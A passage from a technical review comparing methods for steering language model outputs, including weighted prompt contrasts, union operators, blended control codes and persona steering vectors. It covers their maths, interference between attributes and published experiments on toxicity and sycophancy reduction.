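λ1 × KL(P ‖ Q1) + … + λn × KL(P ‖ Qn)

A positive λ penalises distance from a distribution, and a negative λ rewards it. Let Λ be the sum of the λs, and let G be the normalised product of the Qs, each raised to the power λ / Λ. Writing out the logarithms turns the whole expression into Λ × KL(P ‖ G) plus a constant. If Λ is positive, the minimum is at P = G, so

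log P(x) = (λ1 × log Q1(x) + … + λn × log Qn(x)) / Λ + constant

If Λ is negative, the problem asks for the greatest possible distance from G, which has no useful answer.

This explains why Dekoninck and colleagues divide by the sum of the coefficients. Dividing by the sum also makes each persona's strength depend on the other personas' coefficients. If the reference has a coefficient of 1 and the flatterer −0.4, the flatterer's weight in the notation used here is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Adding an alarmist at −0.4 reduces the sum to 0.2, so both personas get a weight of 2. The flatterer's weight has tripled, although its coefficient is the same. If both personas have coefficients of −0.5, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined.

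To test control over several attributes, Dekoninck and colleagues built two formulas from prompts such as "You are a happy assistant." and added a classifier for educational content to one of them. They varied one coefficient at a time, held the others at 1, and ran 1,000 everyday tasks at each setting. Most attributes increased almost linearly with their share of the total weight. Perplexity never exceeded 6.2, compared with at most 4.8 for the prompts used alone. Some settings gave one prompt a coefficient of −1, but no setting subtracted two personas at once.

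Extra prompts don't have to multiply the running time. With speculative sampling, the program writes several tokens using part of the formula, then runs the remaining prompts over all of them at once and rejects tokens where the full formula's probabilities differ too much. This leaves the final distribution unchanged. For two formulas with four terms each, it reduced the number of model runs per token from 4 to 1.32 for one and 1.44 for the other, and more than halved the time. The saving shrinks as the weight grows, because the program then rejects more of the tokens it wrote with the partial formula.

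*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) continues this work with an arithmetic rule for combining next-token distributions that share a background distribution. The idea comes from work on diffusion models, and the goal is a model that behaves as if it had learned all the concepts jointly.

### The union operator

A weighted sum of log-probabilities can hardly introduce a word that one of the distributions considers very unlikely. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a union operator. It solves a variant of the same problem in which each token counts only towards the distribution that gives it the higher probability. The solution is

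union(x) ∝ max(Q1(x), Q2(x))

In one example, a prompt for "an alien and a human" produced only an alien's voice, and summing the two personas' log-probabilities produced a mostly human voice. The union produced text with traits of both.

For subtraction, the operator works as a filter. Subtracting a × union(reference, persona) from the reference gives

q(x) ∝ p0(x) × max(1, persona ratio)^(−w), with w = a / (1 − a)

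Only words that the persona favours lose probability, so the rule is one-sided, like self-debiasing. In the running example with w = 1, "great" falls to 0.176 and the other three words stay in the same proportions to one another. A larger weight removes "great" altogether but never raises "flawed" relative to "risky".

Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on replies to 2,000 toxic 4chan messages. Each cell lists an automatic toxicity score and then perplexity, and lower is better for both.

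| Method | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 / 15.5 | 0.230 / 27.7 | 0.253 / 22.5 |
| Trained classifier | 0.234 / 14.7 | 0.212 / 24.4 | 0.241 / 20.6 |
| Ordinary subtraction, w = 1.5 | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| Union, w = 24 | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |
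| Union, w = 24, with classifier | 0.172 / 11.4 | 0.148 / 23.9 | 0.174 / 20.3 |

At a weight of 24, a word with a persona ratio of only 1.1 loses nine tenths of its probability before normalising, yet the text was about as fluent as without steering. The union's advantage over ordinary subtraction is mostly in fluency, since it reduced toxicity only slightly more on two models and no more on the third. GPT-4 also compared the replies for toxicity and relevance. For Llama 2, it chose the union's reply in 40% of cases and ordinary subtraction's in 38%. For the other two models, the figures were 41% to 33% and 41% to 32%.

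These tests had one unwanted prompt, but the operator extends naturally to several if each token's penalty depends only on its largest ratio under any persona. Naming the flatterer twice then has no effect. Subtracting the flatterer and the alarmist this way with w = 1 gives probabilities of 0.231, 0.462, 0.192 and 0.115, and "great" falls as it should. At large weights, however, "sound" ends up with all the probability because it is the only word that neither persona favours, and every plan gets the same bland verdict. The rule also fails to add up evidence when it should, as when a word suggests two independent unwanted traits.

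### Blended control codes

Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, extended GeDi from one control code to several. They multiply GeDi's topic probabilities together, each with its own exponent ω:

q(x) ∝ p0(x) × P(topic 1 | text, x)^ω1 × P(topic 2 | text, x)^ω2

The exponents always sum to a fixed total strength, so adding a second topic lowers the first topic's exponent instead of raising the total.

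They used four topics (business, science, sports and world news) to steer a model that writes short everyday stories. Perplexity rose slowly up to twice GeDi's usual strength and faster beyond it. To test blending, they generated five versions of a sentence, moving the weight from one topic to another in steps of 25%, then checked whether a topic classifier ranked the versions in the right order. The ranking was clearly better than chance for every pair of topics, and it improved as the total strength grew. Blending worked well for science and sports but less well for science and world news, apparently because world news shares much of its vocabulary with the other topics.

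Readers could notice the blending too. In 75.1% of 201 comparisons, they picked the story that was supposed to change topic over one that kept to a single topic. But when both stories kept to one topic, 51% still reported a change.

These experiments steer towards topics. To avoid several topics, one would instead calculate, for each topic, the probability that the text does not belong to it, and multiply these probabilities. With every exponent at 1, each factor correctly represents a topic's absence, as Bayes' rule requires, and no factor can exceed 1. Fixing the sum of the exponents would reduce double counting but not remove it. If the list contains the flatterer twice and the alarmist once, with equal exponents, the flatterer gets two thirds of the sum.

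### Interference between attributes

Weighted sums have a well-known weakness when prompts overlap. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, give the example of combining "formal response" with "child's tone", which is usually informal and so weakens the first prompt. They propose coefficients that change with each token's probability, and test them against a plain weighted sum and the union operator.

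Llama 2 7B continued film reviews under two prompts, one against toxic language and one for very positive sentiment. The researchers added a request for "slight negative sentiment" to the first prompt so that the two would conflict. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.533 with the weighted sum, 0.442 with the union and 0.556 with the new method.

They then changed the first prompt to ask for the same sentiment as the second. If a weighted sum counts the shared request twice, its score should rise more than the new method's. The weighted sum's score rose by 0.577% for positive reviews and 0.694% for negative ones, while the new method's rose by 0.189% and 0.192%. The larger rise fits double counting, but the effect is tiny. In the first experiment, the weighted sum's score for positive sentiment had already varied between 0.525 and 0.543 when only the relative strength of the prompts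 changed. The comparison also covers only conflicting and matching prompts, and doesn't include a first prompt that leaves sentiment unspecified.

A better measure would track the traits that nobody meant to change. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) defines interference as the average change, in percentage points, in a classifier's confidence for each non-target attribute. The paper studies changes to a model's internal features, but the measure also works for prompt contrasts. In that study, steering only sentiment, with 50 features in each direction, raised the classifier's confidence that one model's text was formal from 57.7% to 94.5%. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes earlier evidence on adding several steering vectors inside the network as mixed, with some studies reporting destructive interference, others reporting mild success, and none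 isolating the cause.

The experiment still missing for personas is to subtract a flatterer and an alarmist, first separately and then together, and have people rate all the replies for both traits. Based on the four-word example, flattery could rise when both are subtracted. Repeating the experiment with two similar personas, such as "flatterer" and "sycophant", would test for double counting.

### Choosing the weights together

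A program can measure how much two personas overlap before it generates anything. At each position in ordinary text, it computes both personas' log-ratios for every candidate token, then correlates the two sets, weighting each token by its reference probability. Two names for one persona have a correlation of 1, and the user can drop one or average the prompts. The flatterer and the alarmist have a correlation of −0.99, so their subtractions mostly cancel, and the alarmist's outweighs the flatterer's because its log-ratios are larger. A correlation near zero makes separate weights more reasonable, although it doesn't prove that the traits are independent.

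Another option is to subtract only once whatever two contrasts share. In their ContrastiveCFG paper, Chang and colleagues mention an earlier image method that cancels the part of the negative guidance parallel to the positive guidance. The equivalent here would be to subtract the flatterer in full, then only the part of the second persona's log-ratios that isn't a multiple of the flatterer's. If the second persona is a synonym of the flatterer, nothing remains, so the double counting disappears. If it is the alarmist, only about 1% of the variance remains, so the program would leave almost all the alarm in place.

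Labelled replies allow a more direct approach. If people have marked which replies they object to, logistic regression can fit all the weights at once:

log-odds of an objection = a + b1 × score 1 + b2 × score 2

where each score is a persona's summed log-ratio. With two identical personas, the data determine only b1 + b2, so the fit uses the evidence once however many names the persona has. Fitting each persona separately would give both the full weight and count it twice. *Drift* (2025) does something similar for personal preferences. It represents a user's taste as a weighted sum of log-ratios for different attribute prompts, fits the weights to a few examples of what the user preferred, and applies the sum while the model writes.

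Near-synonymous personas are still a problem when their weights are fitted jointly. Weights of 5 and −4 may fit the labelled replies as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but give very different results on a new text where the two personas diverge. A penalty on large weights helps by favouring the even split. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) applies a related idea inside the network, where training discourages overlap between the steering vectors and a learned gate sets how strongly each vector acts on each token.

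Without labels, a program could still limit the total shift. It could scale down all the weights by the same factor until the KL divergence from the reference meets a fixed limit, such as the 0.19 that the flatterer alone produces at a weight of 1. If the list contains the flatterer twice, the program halves both weights, which gives the single-persona result. But the limit controls only the distance from the reference. Subtracting the flatterer and the alarmist at a weight of 1 each produces a divergence of only 0.056, so the program would leave the weights unchanged, with "great" at 0.417.

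## How does a contrast of output probabilities compare with a contrast of internal activations?

Every rule so far changes only the network's output probabilities. A program can also use the same pair of prompts to change the network's internal activations during text generation.

### From two prompts to one vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's state is a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, and the output layer at the top turns the final list into logits. A steering vector is a direction in this space of activations. *Steering at the Source* describes a common recipe for personality traits, the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

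1. Write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of every reply, then over all replies with the same kind of prompt.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of the difference to the activations at that layer.

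With h for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the vector and α for the strength,

v = mean h under the trait prompts − mean h under the suppressing prompts

new h = h + α × v

A negative α steers the model away from the trait. Early versions used a single pair of opposing prompts. Later ones averaged over many examples to get a more stable direction, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026).

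The recipe for an activation contrast usually includes a check that an output contrast lacks. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps a reply only if a judge model scores it at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence. This should remove the refusals that would reverse a persona ratio. The check doesn't help if the model hardly ever plays the role, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure gave no usable vector. Transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes solved this.

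Badly matched prompts harm both methods. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that paired prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the vector may then encode these differences instead of the intended concept. Persona vectors have a further source of confusion because the two averages come from different replies. If the flatterer's replies contain many exclamation marks, the vector also reflects the network's state after an exclamation mark. An output contrast avoids this second problem because it runs both prompts over the same reply.

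### What each method needs

| | Output contrast | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | two prompts | about 200 replies and their activations |
| Work for each token | two runs of the model | one run and one addition |
| Access | logits or log-probabilities under both prompts | permission to read and change activations |
| Place of the change | after the last layer | inside the network, with later layers still to come |
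| What is new at each token | the log-ratio | nothing, though the vector's effect can vary |

Steering a model through its internal activations takes less computation than contrasting its outputs under two prompts. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), steering needed no additional run of the model and could still reuse stored results from earlier tokens. An output contrast has to store these results separately for each prompt.

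A vector can also measure a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) takes the dot product of a reply's average activations and the persona vector. A higher value means that the activations point more in the trait's direction. Like the summed log-ratio, this score can rank replies, but it has no built-in probabilistic interpretation.

### A constant bias on the logits

A vector's effect is easiest to calculate just before the output layer. That layer has a list of numbers u(x) for every token x, and the token's logit is the product u(x) · h, meaning that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With the vector added, the logit becomes

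u(x) · (h + α × v) = u(x) · h + α × (u(x) · v)

The last term doesn't contain h, so it is the same in every context. Adding the vector therefore multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor before normalising:

q(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(α × (u(x) · v))

(Most models rescale the final activations before the output layer. If the vector goes in before that step, the size of the bias varies with context, but its pattern across the vocabulary doesn't.)

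After "Your plan is", a fixed bias can exactly reproduce subtraction with a weight of 1 by adding the negative log-ratios, which are −0.69 for "great", 0.18 for "sound", 0.92 for "risky" and 1.10 for "flawed". But the same bias applies in every other sentence. Suppose the text later reads "The museum attracts a", which involves no flattery, and "great" and "good" each have a probability of 0.5 under both prompts, as the start of "great many" or "good many visitors". Both ratios are then 1, so the output contrast changes nothing. If "good" has no bias of its own, the fixed bias still lowers the probability of "great" to 0.33.

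The two methods also fail differently at large strengths. An output contrast pushes the model towards the word with the smallest ratio in the current context, while a fixed bias pushes it towards the same token in every context, so the text would eventually consist of that token repeated.

Persona vectors usually go into a middle layer, where the calculation no longer holds. *RealControlBench* (2026) writes the steered logits as f(h + λv), where λ is the strength and f stands for all the remaining layers together with the output layer. Since f isn't linear, the same vector can change the logits differently in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. For example, the later layers could turn a push towards flattery into a higher logit for "great" in a verdict but leave that logit unchanged in "a great many". Any such adjustment comes from the network's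 own processing, whereas an output contrast measures the difference between the prompts again at every word.

### Prompts act on some tokens more than others

In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far a prompt's effect on a model's activations is from a constant vector. They took replies written under a trait prompt, ran the model over them with and without that prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token, which is the internal counterpart of the log-ratio. A constant vector would match the prompt if these differences all had the same direction and size. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

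They then trained vectors to imitate the prompt's effect, some with a constant strength and some with a strength calculated from each token's activations. The table gives trait scores out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each steering method runs at the strength where its text is as coherent as text from ordinary prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
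|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

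Steering with the usual difference of means did far worse than prompting the model for the trait. Varying the strength by token helped considerably at one layer but made little difference when the vectors acted at all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens. They found that steering at a single layer made the activations at that layer less similar to the prompted ones than no steering did, but made the activations in later layers more similar. A constant vector therefore doesn't have to produce a constant effect.

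### Belief Dynamics

Bigelow and colleagues offer a Bayesian account of steering vectors. Their full formula, the Belief Dynamics model, adds a term for steering to the one for examples of a persona's answers:

log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples in the context, m is the strength of the steering vector, and b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The fitted parameters are a, b, γ and α. Here α is a discount, not a strength as it was earlier. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as a change in the prior odds.

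The derivation of the steering term assumes that activations represent concepts as directions. If a persona's log-odds are a linear function of the activations, moving the activations a distance m along the persona's direction changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the starting point.

The model predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

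N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Near the crossover, a small change in steering strength can therefore change the behaviour abruptly.

The experiments tested 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10 and 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences for each combination. The persona would say half of the test statements and reject the other half, so a constant bias towards "Yes" or "No" couldn't have produced the results. The later layers must have produced different answers from the same vector depending on the statement.

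Predicted and observed crossovers over the five personas correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B (0.98 over all strengths and context lengths) and behaviour on a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels (0.96). It did somewhat less well for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

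The fit covers only moderate steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to one half, even after 128 examples. With another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The predictions are for strengths left out of the fit but drawn from the same range, so they mostly test interpolation. Since only the sum of the terms matters, we can't tell from the data whether steering changes the prior or acts like a fixed piece of evidence.

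### Where an output contrast fits in

The model doesn't include output contrasts, but its formula can be extended to them. For a question with two answers, write L0 for the log-odds of the persona's answer under the reference prompt and L1 for the log-odds under the persona prompt. Subtraction then gives

new log-odds = L0 − w × (L1 − L0)

If the persona prompt adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context, L1 − L0 is constant, and subtraction has the same effect as a steering vector in the Belief Dynamics model. If the prompt instead counts as 16 earlier examples, this gap shrinks as the context grows. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 4 when the context has no examples and √116 − √100 = 0.77 when it has 100. Subtraction with a weight of 1 would therefore lose four fifths of its effect by 100 examples, while a steering vector would keep all of it. Running both prompts with increasing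 numbers of examples and recording the gap could settle which case holds.

Ordinary writing brings out a larger difference, because flatterers and other writers use the same words in different proportions. If steering multiplies the prior odds of a flatterer by k, the mixture of writers becomes

q(x) ∝ p0(x) − (1 − k) × π × p1(x)

where π is the flatterer's posterior without steering. At k = 1 nothing changes, and at k = 0 this is the exact rule for conditioning on the flatterer's absence. With π = 0.2, subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers "great" from 0.30 to 0.237, and no amount of steering can lower it below 0.225. Subtraction with a weight of 1 takes it to 0.095. So if a vector really changed only the prior, steering away from flattery would be closer to "not a flatterer" than subtraction is, and it couldn't produce an exaggerated critic.

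The effect of actual vectors probably doesn't level off so neatly. The usual method subtracts the average activation under prompts that suppress the trait or ask for its opposite, so a negative strength may steer the model towards the opposite persona. The yes-or-no tests can't detect this, because the formula assumes that the persona always gives its own answer and everyone else gives the other one. Testing for it would require steering free-form replies further and further from flattery and checking whether the verdicts level off or turn harsh.

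### Evidence from protein models

The closest head-to-head comparison comes from biology. Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, used ProGen2, a model that writes proteins as sequences of amino acids. They trained one copy on proteins from a group of animals, then trained it further on that group's toxic proteins. Their method, logit-difference amplification, subtracts the toxic copy's predictions from the first copy's with the usual subtraction rule. (Reichherzer and colleagues' study of rare coding failures also contrasted two versions of a model.)

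For each setting, the researchers generated 300 sequences, kept the 200 that the original ProGen2 scored as most plausible, and used a classifier to label them as toxic or harmless. The table gives results at the weight with the lowest predicted toxicity. A negative change in distance means the proteins became more like natural ones, and a negative change in foldability means they became less likely to fold properly.

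| Animal group | Weight | Fall in toxic share, percentage points | Change in distance from natural proteins | Change in foldability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastropods | 1.0 | 29.9 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Lizards, snakes and relatives | 0.8 | 13.5 | −0.26 | −6.95 |
| Arachnids | 0.7 | 11.0 | −0.09 | −1.55 |
| Arthropods | 1.0 | 8.0 | +0.03 | +1.59 |

The output contrast reduced toxicity in all four groups, with little average loss of quality except for lizards and snakes. Steering vectors built from the difference between toxic and harmless proteins did much worse. When a vector was applied at all layers, adding the toxic direction and removing it both reduced toxicity, although they should have had opposite effects. Both also made the proteins less natural and less likely to fold. Evidently, the vectors damaged the sequences so that the classifier no longer classed them as toxic. Adding and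 removing the direction had opposite effects only in the last layers, where a vector acts almost like a constant bias towards certain amino acids.

Fernández Burda and colleagues suggest that the output contrast is more stable because it adjusts the baseline model's own predictions. That may be part of the reason, but the output contrast also came from a cleaner comparison. Its two model copies differed only in the extra training on real toxic proteins, whereas the vector was an average difference between two sets of proteins, which may differ in many other ways. Two persona prompts give a less reliable contrast than two trained copies, because the flatterer a model simulates may not resemble real flatterers. The study is therefore good evidence that output can be damaged even when the unwanted trait is rare, but weaker evidence that an output contrast would outperform a persona vector in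 a chat model.

### Loss of coherence in chat models

Persona vectors can damage ordinary text too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a persona became more noticeable at low steering strengths, then faded as the strength increased. Coherence and relevance fell steadily, approaching zero at the largest strengths. *Steering at the Source* found that coherence held up better when steering away from a trait than towards it, though suppressing the trait too strongly also damaged coherence.

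This damage barely showed in scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For five of the six personas, scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where free-form text had become incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably reveal it either. Studies of output contrasts that rely on such measures could miss the same kind of failure.

The vector's effect depends heavily on where it is applied. *Steering at the Source* traces much of each persona to three attention heads, components through which a token collects information from earlier tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering only these heads gave an average humour score of 60.7 over the range where coherence was at least 80, compared with 17.8 for steering the combined output of a whole layer. Across six personas, each both amplified and suppressed, steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12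 for Llama.

Steering for a shorter time may also help, as Zhu and Zhu propose in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) after comparing steering with prompting inside a single attention head. The head computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and a prompt adds tokens to this average. A steering vector on an existing token changes both that token's weight and the information it contributes. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition, one vector can make up exactly for a missing prompt token. The proof covers one layer and holds all other activations fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

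In experiments with four models and five tasks, steering only a short stretch starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes just that one token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout while preserving more of the model's general ability. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that they could often switch off output guidance early with little loss of success. Both results may occur because an opening that sets the tone keeps influencing every later word.

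### Prompts found from a persona direction

The vector can also help to write a prompt. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) search for short prompts that move the activations away from a persona. For a candidate prompt t with final-token activations e(t), the search maximises

−(e(t) · v) / length of e(t)

minus a penalty for text that the model finds improbable. It keeps 100 candidates of eight tokens each and replaces tokens over 1,000 rounds. One version of the method, RESGA, uses the ordinary difference of means. The other, SAEGA, builds the direction from the 20 internal features that differ most between examples with and without the persona.

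The sycophancy test offers two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the sycophantic answer. The "output-optimised" prompt comes from a search that uses only the output probabilities.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
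| Steering vector | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Output-optimised prompt | 55.8 | 73.5 | 58.7 |
| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 |

Saini and colleagues treat 50% as perfect neutrality and report that both versions reach it, but this is true only for Llama and Qwen, not Gemma. A model that answers at random would also score 50%, so the result doesn't show that the answers became more honest. Some of the prompts contained the letter "b", which could work just because the sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)". Most of the prompts were unreadable, and one that worked against sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,".

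Still, across three traits and three models, RESGA did better than the output-optimised prompt in eight of nine cases. Activations may therefore be a better guide than output probabilities when searching for a prompt. A prompt found using activations could also replace the hand-written reference in an output contrast.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared persona vectors with an output contrast built from the same prompts in the same chat model. Dong and colleagues contrast two system prompts and present the lack of "activation probes" as an advantage. Heyman and Vandeputte compare vectors with prompting but not with an output contrast. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which applies a steering direction at randomly chosen tokens, does not compare its results with those of a related method that acts on logits, citing differences in training, generation and evaluation.

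Comparing the two methods on the same five prompt pairs for sycophancy wouldn't be difficult. One condition would use a persona vector built from the pairs, and another would use subtraction, averaging the log-ratios over the five. A third would apply the exact rule for the flatterer's absence, and a fourth would ask for honest answers. The comparison should use strengths at which the replies are equally coherent, or equally far from the unsteered model in KL divergence. Raters who don't know which method produced a reply would then score it for flattery, harshness and coherence. Including both good and bad plans would show whether a method makes the model more honest or only more negative.
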